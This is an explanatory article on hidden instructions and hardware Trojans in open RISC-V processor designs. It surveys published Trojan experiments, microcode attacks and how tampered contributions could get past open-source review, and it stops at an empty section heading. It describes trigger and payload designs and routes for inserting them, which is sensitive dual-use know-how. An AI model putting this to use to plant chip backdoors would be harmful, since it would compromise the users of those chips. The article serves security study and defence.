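# Tampering with open-source processor designs: hidden instructions and how to check for them

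## What does it mean to add an instruction to an open processor design?

A processor is a circuit that fetches instructions from memory and carries them out. Each instruction is a pattern of bits, called its encoding. The instruction set architecture, or ISA, specifies which encodings a processor accepts and what each must do. Compilers and operating systems depend on the ISA, and a program built for one ISA can run on processors from different makers. In 2010, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley began RISC-V, an ISA that anyone may implement without a fee. Engineers have since published complete RISC-V processor designs. Anyone can read these designs, and many people can propose changes to them.

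This openness raises the worry that a contributor, someone who writes the design software, or someone who works in the factory could add a function that the documentation omits. A hidden instruction is an encoding, or a sequence of encodings, that makes a processor do something its documentation does not state. A team at the University of Illinois made processors with hidden functions in 2008. Finding a hidden instruction is harder than adding one, and the difficulty depends on how much of the chip is open and on what the documentation was supposed to cover.

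### Open ISA, open core, open chip

An open ISA is a public document. RISC-V International, the nonprofit that maintains the RISC-V specification, compares it to a dictionary, which cannot run programs. The specification's *Introduction* presents RISC-V as an interface that software sees and that many different circuits can implement. *Hardware That Is Less Untrusted* (Minnich, 2020) also distinguishes the specification, which defines how a processor has to work, from the processors themselves, which companies such as Nvidia, Western Digital and SiFive build.

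An open core is a processor design whose source code anyone can read. Examples include Ibex, CVA6 and the VeeR family, which began at Western Digital. The RISC-V licence does not require a company to publish its core, and RISC-V International says "the source code can be completely closed." So a chip sold as RISC-V may contain a core that nobody outside the manufacturer has read. The RISC-V trademark does little to rule out added instructions, because RISC-V International licenses it for compliant products, which may include custom instructions.

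Some projects also open the layout and the manufacturing process. In *Basilisk*, Sauter, Benz and colleagues (2025) present a 64-bit RISC-V system that can run Linux and that they call the largest end-to-end open-source chip to date. It has the equivalent of about 2.7 million logic gates on 34 square millimetres. They used open design tools, and the German institute IHP provided the open 130-nanometre process, which is some two decades behind the leading edge.

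Most chips that people call open fall well short of this. The Baochip-1x, a microcontroller by the hardware designer Andrew Huang, is partly open. Its VexRiscv core is open, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chip on a 22-nanometre process, according to Halfacree's *Andrew "bunnie" Huang Prepares the "dabao," a Dev Board*. The makers' campaign page on Crowd Supply, *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x*, lists "most" of the source for the compute logic as open. Crowd Supply also carries their stronger statement that everything able to compute on data can be simulated and inspected, while other components stay closed. Huang estimates in *Baochip-1x* that building a fully open ecosystem able to produce competitive chips could take more than a decade.

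Huang also concludes, in *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, that open hardware is "precisely as trustworthy as closed hardware", because publishing the manufacturing masks of a billion-transistor processor is of little use to a buyer who cannot compare them with the chip. This seems right about the finished chip but too strong about the source code, because reviewers can at least read the alteration if a contributor tampers with a published core.

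### From specification to silicon

A processor design takes several forms on its way to a buyer, and different people control each of them.

Engineers start from the specification and write register-transfer level code, or RTL, which describes how data moves between storage elements on each clock cycle. *Martin Fink’s Ferrite Engineering Lifts the Lid on 'Schrödinger's Instruction'* (De Vile, 2026) describes thousands of engineers translating the specification by hand from a natural-language PDF, and presents using an existing open core as the easier alternative. A synthesis program then converts the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. A place-and-route program positions the gates and draws the wires to produce the layout, which the foundry uses to manufacture the chip.

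| Form | What it consists of | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | Text that defines each instruction | Members of the standards body, in public |
| RTL | Source code of the core | Maintainers, outside contributors, suppliers of reused blocks, anyone who takes over one of their accounts |
| Netlist | Gates and their connections | Developers of the synthesis program, the engineer who runs it, suppliers of gate libraries |
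| Layout | Geometric drawing of each layer | Developers of the place-and-route program, the layout team, suppliers of ready-drawn blocks such as memories |
| Silicon | The physical chip | Mask makers, the foundry, packaging and test firms, later distributors and resellers |

A change to one form of the design carries forward into every later form but does not appear in the earlier ones. Reviewers can therefore find a contributor's change to the RTL by reading the RTL, but they cannot find a change made by the foundry that way.

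Many different netlists can implement the same RTL. For example, Sauter and colleagues cut the area of their design by a factor of 1.6 by improving their synthesis flow, which they built on the open program Yosys. A reviewer therefore has to check whether the netlist behaves as the RTL does, and cannot rely on recognizing a familiar arrangement of gates.

*CPU backdoors*, an essay on Dan Luu's blog, points out that someone with access to hardware source code can edit it as easily as software. For an open core, anyone with an account can propose such an edit, though getting it accepted is harder. Tampering at the factory requires much better access, but the essay suggests that the edit itself could be small. Chip designers scatter unused gates across the silicon so that they can fix bugs by rewiring a few of the upper metal layers. Such a fix can be made to partly finished chips and take weeks,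 while a change to the bottom layers takes about three months. Someone at the foundry could use the same spare gates. According to the essay, chip companies would reply that their measurements of early chips would expose the change, but this is doubtful because other hardware has shipped with backdoors.

Tampering can also happen after manufacture. Many commercial processors accept patches to their internal instruction code, so whoever controls the key that signs them can change what an instruction does. Huang describes a cruder method, in which someone buys a product, tampers with it, puts it back in its box and returns it to the seller.

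### How a decoder turns bits into actions

The most direct way to add an instruction is to change the decoder, the part of the core that reads an instruction's encoding and sets the control signals for the rest of the core. One group of signals selects the operation in the arithmetic unit. Others determine whether the result goes into a register, whether the core writes to memory, and whether it abandons the instruction and raises an exception.

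Two instructions can differ by a single bit, as addition (ADD) and subtraction (SUB) do in RISC-V. Both are 32 bits long and have 0110011 in their lowest seven bits, the opcode. Two more fields, funct3 and funct7, select the operation, and the remaining bits specify the registers. In RISC-V International's instruction listing, ADD has 0000000 in funct7 and SUB has 0100000.

The two selecting fields have ten bits between them, giving 1,024 combinations under this one opcode. The base instruction set uses ten of them, the multiplication and division extension uses eight more, and other standard extensions use some of the rest. Suppose an engineer builds a small core without the multiplier and, to save gates, tells ADD from SUB by that single bit and ignores the other six bits of funct7. Every correct program still works, but 64 values of funct7 now produce an addition, and the manual lists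 only one of them. The engineer has added 63 undocumented encodings of ADD without intending any harm.

Unlike an extra way to add numbers, an extra way to gain control of the machine is dangerous. RISC-V's main defence against this is its privilege levels, the processor modes that limit what the running software may do. RISC-V International's *Introduction* to the privileged architecture defines three. Applications normally run in user mode and operating systems in supervisor mode. Machine mode, which every implementation must have, is for the most trusted code and has "unfettered access to the whole machine". When software attempts an operation that its level forbids, the core raises an exception, and more privileged software usually takes over. Some cores add a debug mode with even more access than machine mode.

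A two-bit code represents the current privilege level: 00 for user, 01 for supervisor and 11 for machine. To keep one program out of another's memory, an operating system relies on the hardware to change that code only when the rules allow. This makes privilege an important target for a hardware Trojan, a deliberate, concealed change to a chip or its design. A Trojan has a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, the effect it then has. *CPU backdoors* picks privilege escalation as the simplest powerful payload, because when the processor itself grants the privilege, it bypasses both the operating system and any virtual machine around it.

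### What the specification requires of unused encodings

RISC-V International divides the possible instruction encodings into three groups. Standard encodings belong to instructions it has defined. It keeps reserved encodings free for standard instructions it may define later. Custom encodings are for vendors, and it promises never to use them for standard instructions.

RISC-V International's *Extending RISC-V* sets aside four major opcodes for custom instructions, each with 25 free bits. That makes 2<sup>27</sup>, or about 134 million, encodings, an eighth of all the 32-bit instruction words in the standard format. Vendors can also reuse standard space that a chip does not need. On a chip without floating-point arithmetic, for example, they can put their own instructions under the seven major opcodes normally used for floating point. The same bits can therefore encode a floating-point multiplication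 on one chip and a proprietary instruction on another, so a general table of RISC-V encodings cannot settle what a given chip should do. A reviewer needs the documentation for the core itself, such as CVA6's *Privileged RISC-V ISA*, a version of the privileged specification tailored to one configuration of that open core.

The RISC-V ISA does not require an exception for every encoding that it leaves undefined. RISC-V International's *RV32I Base Integer Instruction Set, Version 2.1* calls the behaviour of a core that decodes a reserved instruction "UNSPECIFIED", meaning that it is intentionally left unconstrained. Some platforms may require an illegal-instruction exception, and others may let vendors put their own extensions in the reserved space. The ISA does fix the behaviour in a few cases. For example, a 32-bit word of zeros is illegal on every RISC-V processor, so that a program that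 jumps into blank memory stops quickly.

Stricter rules exist, but they are optional. RISC-V International's *RVA23 Profiles* sets out the features that a 64-bit application processor must provide so that software can rely on them. It "strongly" recommends exceptions for unimplemented opcodes but does not require them. A vendor can also claim an option called Ssstrict, which forbids vendor extensions in standard or reserved space and requires an exception for any unimplemented opcode there. Even on a chip that meets Ssstrict, the behaviour of the 134 million encodings in the custom space is unspecified.

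A core can conform to RISC-V and still do things its manual omits, because an undocumented instruction in reserved space does not necessarily violate the base ISA. A buyer who wants every undocumented encoding to raise an exception has to make that a separate requirement and include the custom space in it. An encoding that appears to work does not prove that the core has extra circuitry, because RISC-V allows firmware to catch the exception and emulate a missing instruction transparently to the program.

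### A decoder with eight encodings

A toy processor, used here as an example, encodes each instruction in three bits. This allows eight encodings, of which its manual documents five. The table compares three decoders that an engineer might build for it.

| Encoding | Manual | Careful decoder | Careless decoder | Tampered decoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 000 | ADD | ADD | ADD | ADD |
| 001 | SUB | SUB | SUB | SUB |
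| 010 | AND | AND | AND | AND |
| 011 | LOAD | LOAD | LOAD | LOAD |
| 100 | STORE | STORE | STORE | STORE |
| 101 | nothing | exception | exception | exception |
| 110 | nothing | exception | STORE | exception |
| 111 | nothing | exception | exception | switch to machine mode |

The three bits are labelled *a*, *b* and *c*. The careful decoder turns on the "write to memory" signal when *a* is 1, *b* is 0 and *c* is 0. The careless decoder does not check *b*, so it needs slightly less logic. The two decoders give the same results for the five documented encodings and differ only at 110, which the careless decoder treats as a second STORE. The tampered decoder has an extra rule for 111, with a payload that no documented instruction has.

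All three decoders pass a complete test of the documented instructions, and so do many others. Even if each of the three undocumented encodings can only raise an exception or copy one of the five documented instructions, it has six options, so 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 different decoders pass. Telling them apart by testing requires trying the undocumented encodings too, which takes almost no time for a toy design. It is also manageable for a real 32-bit instruction word, which has about 4.3 billion values. At a million attempts per second, trying them all takes about 72 minutes.

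### Four cases

So what counts as an added instruction? There are four cases worth keeping apart, because they call for different checks.

A vendor may add a custom instruction, such as one that speeds up encryption, and describe it in the manual. The custom space is meant for this. Reviewers still have to check that the instruction does nothing beyond its description.

Undocumented instructions can be accidental, such as the second STORE in the carelessly written decoder or the remains of an abandoned feature. Accidents can be as dangerous as attacks. For example, GhostWrite, a flaw in the C910 core from the Chinese company T-Head, lets ordinary programs write to any physical memory address.

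A deliberate hidden instruction is an encoding that someone has purposely given an undocumented function, like 111 in the tampered decoder. In the circuit it may look exactly like an accident, and a competent attacker would presumably prefer a change that passes for a mistake. The difference is the intention of the person who made the change, and evidence of that has to come from outside the circuit, such as the history of who proposed the change and how they explained it.

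The last case involves no new encoding. A documented instruction behaves as the manual describes, except when it receives secret data or follows a secret sequence of other instructions. In the toy processor, ADD could return the correct sum for every pair of numbers but also switch to machine mode for one particular pair.

A list of valid encodings cannot show whether a documented instruction behaves correctly. Write $e$ for an encoding and $s$ for the state of the processor, meaning the contents of its registers, memory and internal storage. The manual defines the correct next state $g(e, s)$ for each documented encoding, and the core produces $f(e, s)$. The core misbehaves if $f$ and $g$ differ for even one combination of $e$ and $s$. The list contains only values of $e$, so ADD appears on both the chip's list and the manual's even if the core executes it incorrectly in some states.

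Trying each encoding once does little better, since it tests each instruction in only one of a vast number of possible states. If the toy processor has 32-bit registers, ADD has 2<sup>64</sup> possible pairs of inputs. At a billion additions per second, a tester would need about 585 years to try them all. *CPU backdoors* uses an Intel instruction, fyl2x, whose two 80-bit inputs give an attacker 160 bits in which to hide a trigger. The attacker can make the trigger longer by having the circuit check additional registers.

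The choice of instruction also affects who can trigger the payload. A browser is unlikely to produce fyl2x from a web page's code, so the attacker would probably need to run their own program on the machine. But a web page can make the browser run ordinary floating-point addition. According to the essay, checks added to such a common instruction through a patch would slow it noticeably, though someone who can edit the hardware should be able to avoid the delay. These attacks are a thought experiment, and the essay reports no known case of a processor backdoor in use.

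A secret sequence of instructions can work in much the same way. A hidden counter advances each time the next instruction in the sequence arrives and resets when any other instruction does. The toy processor's five documented instructions allow about 95 trillion sequences of length twenty. Every instruction in the secret sequence is documented and gives the correct result until the payload acts. The attacker still has to build the secret into the design, because comparing two registers with a stored value takes extra gates and tracking a sequence takes extra storage.

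## How much circuitry does a hidden function need?

Published experiments suggest that a hidden function needs very little circuitry. In those that measured the added logic, it made up less than 1% of the processor, and one working Trojan for a 64-bit RISC-V core needs only 144 gates. Most of these Trojans add no new instruction encoding and activate on secret data or a secret sequence of instructions.

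### Hardware that supports attacks

In *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* (2008), King, Tucek and colleagues modified Leon3, an open processor design that implements the SPARC instruction set. IBM researchers had already simulated a 406-gate circuit whose only function was to leak keys from an encryption chip. Stealing a password would have required a different circuit. King and colleagues instead added two general-purpose mechanisms to the processor and left the details of each attack to software.

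The first mechanism gives a program unchecked access to memory. The added circuit monitors the data passing through the processor for a secret sequence of bytes. The memory management unit normally checks each access against the program's privilege level. When the sequence appears, it stops checking, and any program can read and write the operating system's memory. The mechanism took 959 extra gates, an increase of 0.05%. The team used it for a privilege-escalation attack, in which an ordinary program switches off the protection, finds its own entry in the operating system's records and gives itself the rights of root, the account that controls the whole machine. The attack requires no password prompt and leaves nothing in the operating system's logs.

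The second mechanism, which they call shadow mode, is a concealed execution mode with full privileges. It runs firmware that the operating system cannot see. The firmware sits in a reserved part of the caches, the small memories inside the processor that hold recently used data and instructions, so running it causes almost no activity outside the processor. Shadow mode took 1,341 extra gates, or 0.08%, and supports two attacks:

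- The login backdoor starts with a network packet that the target never asked for. The operating system has to read the packet before it can discard it, and this sets off the Trojan, which loads the packet's contents as firmware. The firmware then makes the login program accept a password of the attacker's choice for any account, and removes itself after the login.
- The password stealer watches for programs that ask for passwords, records what the user types and sends it out over the network.

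The privilege escalation and the login backdoor ran on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The processor ran Linux at 40 MHz. The password stealer ran only in a simulator. The FPGA version of shadow mode relied on a small piece of ordinary software for one step, so a complete version might need somewhat more than 1,341 gates.

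Neither mechanism lowered the processor's clock speed, because neither lies on the slowest path through the circuit. But shadow mode takes cache space away from other programs, which slows them down. King and colleagues measured this with four computing benchmarks and a download test. When an attacker briefly used the backdoor to log in and steal the password file, the tests took 1.34% longer on average. They took 1.32% longer when the attacker did the same on an unmodified processor with the real root password, so almost none of the delay came from the hidden hardware. When the backdoor was active all the time, the tests took 13.0% longer.

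A 13% slowdown is large enough to notice, at least for someone with a clean chip to compare. The slowdown would probably be smaller on a processor with bigger caches, since this one had only a 4-kilobyte instruction cache and an 8-kilobyte data cache.

### The trigger costs more than the payload

A more recent Trojan is much smaller and does roughly what the first Leon3 mechanism does. In *The Design and Implementation of an Open-Source Hardware Trojan*, Moschos and Keromytis (2022) describe adding it to the RTL of CVA6. The operating system marks each page of memory as open or closed to ordinary programs, and the processor checks the mark before it allows an access. The Trojan subverts this check when a program writes to memory, so an ordinary program can overwrite the data of the kernel, the core of the operating system.

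The payload takes 14 gates. The trigger, which checks the core's registers for a secret value, takes 130 gates if that value is 128 bits long. So about 90% of the Trojan's gates keep it inactive until the attacker wants to use it. A longer secret helps the attacker because each extra bit adds only about one gate but doubles the number of values a tester would have to try. A 128-bit secret has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values.

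On an FPGA, the Trojan used 30 lookup tables (the FPGA's basic logic elements), about 0.045% of the core's 66,133. Moschos and Keromytis ran standard RISC-V test programs on the tampered core in simulation without errors. They also simulated Linux booting on the clean and tampered cores, and found that the Trojan left the core's other internal signals unaffected. In the attack, a kernel module stored a number in protected memory and a user program then changed it. Moschos and Keromytis still planned to insert the Trojan into a finished chip layout.

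A trigger can also detect a sequence of instructions. *On Modeling and Detecting Trojans in Instruction Sets* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a Trojan that activates after an unlikely sequence of normal instructions followed by an illegal one, an encoding that the specification does not define. It then takes control of Linux through a hidden interrupt. This comes closest to a hidden instruction in the everyday sense because the attacker uses an undocumented encoding, but the encoding has its secret effect only after the right sequence.

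An overlapping team had worked out the design in 2020. In *HIT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues put it into miniMIPS, a small processor core. An ordinary interrupt makes the processor stop what it is doing and run a routine chosen by the operating system. The hidden interrupt instead sends it to an address in the user's part of memory, where the attacker has already placed a program. That program runs with full privileges and can, for example, copy the file that holds the root password.

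The team wanted a sequence of instructions that normal programs would almost never produce and that a small circuit could recognize. They generated random candidates, discarded those that would take up too much area and kept the least likely of the rest. The best had 11 instructions. The finished Trojan enlarged the processor by 0.85%, and they calculated the probability of a normal program triggering it as about 10<sup>−40</sup>. This is only a rough guide, because they multiplied the frequencies of the individual instructions as if each occurred independently, and real programs contain recurring patterns.

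They then simulated four random programs with more than 10,000 instructions in total, and none got past the third step of the sequence. This is weak evidence that the Trojan is hard to find, because a modern processor executes 10,000 instructions in a fraction of a millisecond, and such a short test would also miss triggers that are much more common. The core's response to illegal instructions seems more telling. The programs included four, two of which were the Trojan's own, and the core raised the ordinary illegal-instruction exception for all of them, so trying every encoding once would not expose the Trojan.

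### Why reuse keeps the additions small

A processor already contains most of what an attacker needs. Shadow mode stores its firmware in the existing caches and can load its first instructions through the circuits that reset the processor. It takes control at the right moment by using the debugging hardware, which lets programmers halt a program at a chosen point. King and colleagues had to extend this existing hardware so that it would also react to chosen data values.

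The CVA6 Trojan needs just 14 gates for its payload for much the same reason. The core already has the circuits that carry out a write and decide whether to allow it, so the attacker only has to interfere with the decision. The miniMIPS Trojan reuses existing circuitry in its trigger, which reads the decoder's output signals to tell instructions apart instead of examining all the bits again. Zhang and colleagues found that this shrank the circuit that follows the sequence, whatever the sequence's length.

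*ATTRITION* (2022) presents a method for designing Trojans that escape detection. It builds triggers from signals that rarely take a particular value in normal use, so the attacker in effect uses the processor's own circuits to recognize the secret input. The paper includes two examples in the open processor mor1kx. One monitors four such signals, including one on the system bus and one in the circuit that fetches instructions, and sends the processor into an endless loop when the right instructions arrive. The other gives the attacker supervisor mode after a sequence that takes 12 clock cycles.

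Some attacks add no gates. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) presents a privilege-escalation backdoor for the open Ibex core, designed for insertion at the foundry stage. The backdoor replaces some of the core's standard cells, the ready-made building blocks of a layout, with others that look the same under a microscope. On an FPGA, the circuit depends on a configuration file, and Puschner and Becker (2024) present a way to manipulate that file with little reverse engineering.

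### Changing an instruction without changing the circuit

Some processors carry out instructions by running an internal program called microcode. A single addition, for example, might take three steps: fetch the first number, fetch the second, then add them and store the result. Many commercial processors accept patches that update this program.

Albartus, Nasenberg and colleagues (2021), in *On the Design and Misuse of Microcoded (Embedded) Processors*, tested malicious microcode updates on their own RISC-V core because they knew of no suitable open core with modern microcode. Their experiment therefore tests a technique and does not show that an existing public core is vulnerable. The core ran on an FPGA, and they assumed that the attacker could install any update. In practice an attacker would normally need the signing key, although other researchers have bypassed the protection on some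 Intel and AMD processors.

Their first Trojan defeats secure boot, which checks that a device's firmware is genuine before starting it. The check still detects firmware that is not genuine, but the Trojan changes how the processor executes the one branch instruction that acts on the result, so the device starts the firmware anyway. The team demonstrated this with signature-checking code from Google's Chrome OS.

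The other two Trojans steal keys from AES, a widely used encryption method. The first makes an instruction take slightly longer when parts of its two inputs match. An attacker can work out the key by timing many encryptions. The attack took about 50,000 measurements for the AES code in the OpenSSL and GnuTLS libraries and about 200,000 for a third implementation. The second activates when the processor encrypts one particular message chosen by the attacker, and the output then reveals the key.

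Microcode Trojans slow the processor instead of adding gates. The secure-boot Trojan slowed the worst-affected benchmark by about 10%. The Trojan that waits for a chosen message has to track more, and it increased the run time of an AES benchmark from 2.16 million to 4.26 million clock cycles. Albartus and colleagues report a 49% overhead because they divide the extra cycles by the slower total, but the run time almost doubled compared with the clean processor. This Trojan is well hidden from functional tests, but an owner who keeps performance records could hardly miss the slowdown.

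An update could also add a new instruction, such as one that raises the privilege level. This works only if the update can also change the decoder, because a fixed decoder would reject the new encoding. The team's core allows this, since the table that links encodings to microcode is in memory that an update can rewrite. None of their three Trojans adds an instruction, but they suggest a variant of the AES attack in which the Trojan saves the key inside the processor and a hidden instruction retrieves it later.

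### A chip with four Trojans

Hepp and Sigl, of the Technical University of Munich, had a chip made. It is a microcontroller based on an open-source RISC-V design, with added circuits for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. *RISC-V Triplet* (Schupp, Karl and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a 32-bit processor made on a 65-nanometre process and reports that a reverse-engineering laboratory received it to look for the Trojans in it.

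The four Trojans range from a simple one that stops the chip from working to one that transmits data through changes in power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. They take up little room, and a layout drawing in *Platzierung der Hardwaretrojaner* (Hepp, 2021) marks them as "a small amount of additional circuit elements". Some were still easy to notice because they caused warnings in the design software. Those that changed the course of a running program disturbed the design less, but also needed secret changes to the program.

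The assumed attacker is the supplier of the base design. *CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026), a scoring system for attacks that involve hardware reverse engineering, rates the data-transmitting Trojan at 4.15 out of 10. The Trojan scores 7.4 for impact but only 3.8 for exploitability, partly because the attacker has to alter both the RTL and the software that compiles programs for the chip. Picking up the leaked data is easier and needs only ordinary laboratory equipment.

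| Experiment | Core | Stage of insertion | Added size | Effect | Where it ran |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| King and colleagues, memory access | Leon3 (SPARC) | RTL | 959 gates (0.05%) | A program can access all memory | FPGA |
| King and colleagues, shadow mode | Leon3 (SPARC) | RTL | 1,341 gates (0.08%) | Login backdoor, password theft | FPGA; password theft in simulation |
| Moschos and Keromytis | CVA6 (RISC-V) | RTL | 144 gates | A program can overwrite kernel memory | Simulation and FPGA |
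| Albartus and colleagues | Their own 32-bit RISC-V core | Microcode update | No gates, but slower programs | Secure-boot bypass, theft of AES keys | FPGA |
| Zhang and colleagues | miniMIPS (MIPS) | Processor design, before synthesis | 0.85% of area | A user's program runs with full privileges | Simulation |
| Hepp and Sigl | 32-bit RISC-V microcontroller | RTL, plus changes to the compiler software | A small number of cells | From stopping the chip to leaking data | Manufactured chip |

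The percentages depend on the size of the host as well as the Trojan, so the same circuit is a larger share of a small core like miniMIPS than of a large one. On a chip the size of Basilisk, which has 2.7 million gates, the CVA6 Trojan would account for roughly one gate in 19,000.

### Why most attacks also need software

A circuit that monitors bits has no built-in way to recognize a password or a bank transfer. Albartus and colleagues describe the attacker as having unlimited capabilities but limited information. Microcode can change any instruction, but it is very difficult to detect from microcode whether the processor is setting up a secure internet connection, which the operating system can find out easily. A circuit that could detect this on its own, search for valuable data and send it away would be far larger than any in the table. Attackers therefore use the hardware to remove a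 barrier and use software for the rest.

The attacker often has to supply that software. The first Leon3 mechanism, the CVA6 Trojan and the miniMIPS Trojan all require the attacker to run a program on the target, though an ordinary user account is enough. Such a Trojan seems most dangerous on a machine that strangers share, such as a rented server, and much less dangerous in a controller that runs only its owner's programs. The attacker's program is also visible to the operating system, at least until it takes control, so someone might catch the attack without suspecting the chip.

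An attacker doesn't need an account to use the Leon3 login backdoor, because the attacker's software arrives in a network packet. For a machine without a network connection, King and colleagues suggest using data from a USB stick, which the operating system has to read to identify the file system. So keeping strangers from running programs is not a complete defence.

Microcode Trojans can also exploit software that the victim already runs. The attacker then has to know that software in detail, and an update to it can break the Trojan. Updates are less of an obstacle when the target is encryption code, which rarely changes. When Albartus and colleagues checked OpenSSL's optimized AES code for x86 processors, it had not changed for more than eight years.

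### What the experiments leave untested

In all of these experiments, the researchers had full access to the design. They could edit any file, test the result and try again, and they did not have to persuade a project's maintainers to accept the change. The experiments show that a tampered core can work, but they provide little evidence about whether an outsider could get one published under a trusted project's name.

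A hidden function can take up a larger share of a processor's source code than of its circuitry. The memory-access mechanism added 68 lines to Leon3's 11,195, and shadow mode added 117. Those additions are 0.6% and 1.0% of the code, more than ten times their share of the gates. A reviewer would also see the new lines together as a proposed change, rather than scattered through the whole design. Some of them affect memory protection, where an unexplained change ought to raise questions. An attacker would have to make the code look useful or harmless, which none of these teams needed to do.

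Baehr, Hepp and colleagues (2022) argue in *Open Source Hardware Design and Hardware Reverse Engineering* that open source minimizes the threat of Trojans in supplied designs, and may even eliminate it, because anyone who uses a design can verify it. They also argue that the danger increases at the foundry, where the published source helps an attacker find a good place for a Trojan. The claim about foundries is convincing, but the claim about supplied designs depends on somebody verifying the design and recognizing a Trojan in it. Hepp and Sigl's own scenario has a malicious supplier of an open design, so openness alone can't be enough.

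The processors are also fairly simple. Leon3 ran at 40 MHz, and the microcoded core handles one instruction at a time. Faster processors often execute instructions out of order. Albartus and colleagues warn that this, or an interruption from another program, could stop a sequence trigger from working or set it off by mistake. A trigger that compares register contents should be less affected, and Moschos and Keromytis say that theirs keeps working when the operating system switches between programs. None of the teams followed a tampered core through later revisions by other developers, who might break the Trojan or accidentally discover it while changing something else.

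## Could a contributor get a tampered change accepted?

A patient contributor probably could. Open processor projects typically require changes to pass a review and automated tests, which mainly catch honest mistakes. Nobody appears to have found a malicious contribution to a public processor core, but this is only weak evidence that none exists, because engineers who find a mistake usually fix it without asking whether it was deliberate.

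### Who decides what goes into a core

Ibex, CVA6 and VeeR all keep their RTL on GitHub, a site for sharing source code. A contributor copies the code, edits the copy and opens a pull request, a proposal that shows every changed line and lets other people comment. If the reviewers are satisfied, someone with write access, called a committer in most projects, merges the change into the main version.

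The British nonprofit lowRISC maintains both Ibex and OpenTitan, a project that designs open security chips around Ibex and publishes more detailed rules. OpenTitan's contribution rules require "an explicit positive review" before a committer merges a pull request. Committers can merge their own changes once they have that approval. OpenTitan's Technical Committee appoints committers by vote. At least 60% of its members must take part, and 75% of the votes must be in favour. The committee has five members, so three votes can be enough to appoint a committer.

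CVA6 comes from OpenHW Group, whose contribution rules aim to protect companies preparing the core for commercial chips. A new feature has to be optional and off by default, so it adds no circuitry to chips that don't use it. The maintainers also have to be able to identify and remove all of it, which they call the "parachute" rule. These rules give some protection against tampering, since a chipmaker can leave out a suspicious feature. But a bug fix is of little use if it is off by default, and OpenHW Group describes bug fixing as "always welcome", so an attacker would do better to submit a tampered change as a bug fix.

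VeeR belongs to CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation project. Its committers elect new committers by simple majority, and its steering committee can appoint them by a two-thirds vote. A change to Rocket Chip, another of CHIPS Alliance's open RISC-V cores, requires passing tests and one administrator's approval. CHIPS Alliance's technical council normally requires more approvals for changes to its own policy documents, with two approvals and a 72-hour wait.

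| | Ibex within OpenTitan | CVA6 | VeeR EL2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who merges | Committers, whom the Technical Committee appoints | Committers, whom existing committers elect | Committers, whom existing committers or the steering committee elect |
| Review | At least one positive review | The maintainer has to be satisfied | A committer reviews the change |
| Automatic tests | Format and style checks, simulation, short tests on an FPGA | Existing tests with a new feature off, and the contributor's own test with it on | Format checks, tests of individual blocks, official RISC-V test programs, random programs |
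| What contributors sign | A contributor licence agreement, which they accept again with every change | The Eclipse Contributor Agreement | The CHIPS Alliance contributor licence agreement |

The tests for VeeR EL2 are fairly extensive. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Verification*, one tool generates random sequences of instructions, runs them on both the simulated core and a separate reference simulator, and reports any difference. Other tests switch between privilege levels or run standard benchmarks. Together, the tests should catch a change that breaks an ordinary instruction, but they would almost certainly not activate a Trojan that, like Moschos and Keromytis's, is triggered by a long secret value.

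OpenTitan also keeps a list, *BLOCKFILE*, of files that nobody can change unless two committers authorize the change. The list has entries for the RTL of Ibex and many other parts of the chip, but OpenTitan has switched those entries off. The three active entries protect only the list itself and the scripts that enforce it. Switching the RTL entries back on would be an easy way to stop a single reviewer from letting a Trojan through.

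### Ways into the design

The most obvious way to submit a tampered change is in an ordinary pull request. Code review at OpenTitan is mainly meant to ensure that a change solves the problem it addresses. Reviewers also check its style, comments, documentation and structure, but the project's review guide does not list unneeded functions among the things to check. The guide warns contributors that the initial review is often "the most scrutiny a given piece of code will get", so a Trojan that gets past it may never get another careful review.

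A committer could add a tampered change more easily. The Eclipse Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts OpenHW's projects, lets committers push their own content as well as merge other people's, although a project can set stricter rules. Anyone who steals a committer's account can do the same, but the account's owner may notice the thief's changes. A malicious committer does not face that risk and also knows what colleagues tend to check.

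An attacker can also tamper with a component that the project imports. OpenTitan copies Ibex from lowRISC's repository with a script that records the exact version and lists the changes since the last import. The example list in OpenTitan's *Work with hardware code in external repositories* has one item, a spelling correction in the multiplication and division unit. The person who made the change also wrote that description, so a reviewer has to read the code to confirm that it's accurate.

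CVA6 gets one of its caches from a separate repository. In February 2026 a bot proposed an update to that cache, titled as a move from version 04de808 to version 7d99ef4 in the listing on Ecosyste.ms, which tracks such proposals. A reviewer has to look up both versions in the other repository to see what the update does. The project did not merge this one. Other RISC-V cores use the same cache, according to a comment on Beaton's *OpenHW CVA6* (2025), the proposal that made CVA6 a separate Eclipse project, so a single tampered update could reach several designs.

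Some RTL is generated by programs. OpenTitan, for example, produces its top-level wiring, its main interconnect and the register interfaces of many blocks from configuration files and templates. It also stores the generated RTL in the repository, so that people can build the chip without running the generators. If someone tampers with the stored RTL by hand, anyone can expose the change by running the generator again and comparing its output with the stored copy. The comparison won't expose a Trojan inserted through a template, because the generator will reproduce it. Reviewers therefore have to read the templates too, and a short edit to one can affect many files.

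An attacker could also try to change what the core is checked against. The Sail model, a precise description of RISC-V that testers can run as a reference, is an open project. *Contributing*, its guide for contributors, requires every change to build without new regressions. If an attacker put the same error into both the model and the core, comparing them would show no difference. CHIPS Alliance can test VeeR against three different simulators, so an error in one would probably show up in a test against another. The specification is a poor target because only members can contribute to it, according to RISC-V International's *GitHub Repo Structure & Administration*, and a function that appears in the public specification is no longer hidden. The contributor's own tests offer less protection, because someone who plants a secret trigger is unlikely to write a test for it.

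An attacker can also bypass the maintainers by publishing an altered copy under a familiar name. The licences of these cores allow anyone to modify and redistribute them, and legitimate copies of Ibex already exist on other sites. Git, the program that tracks the versions, calculates each version's identifier from its files and history, so an altered copy has a different identifier. Users can detect the alteration by comparing that identifier with the correct one, which they need to get from the original project.

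### Why careful reviewers can miss a Trojan

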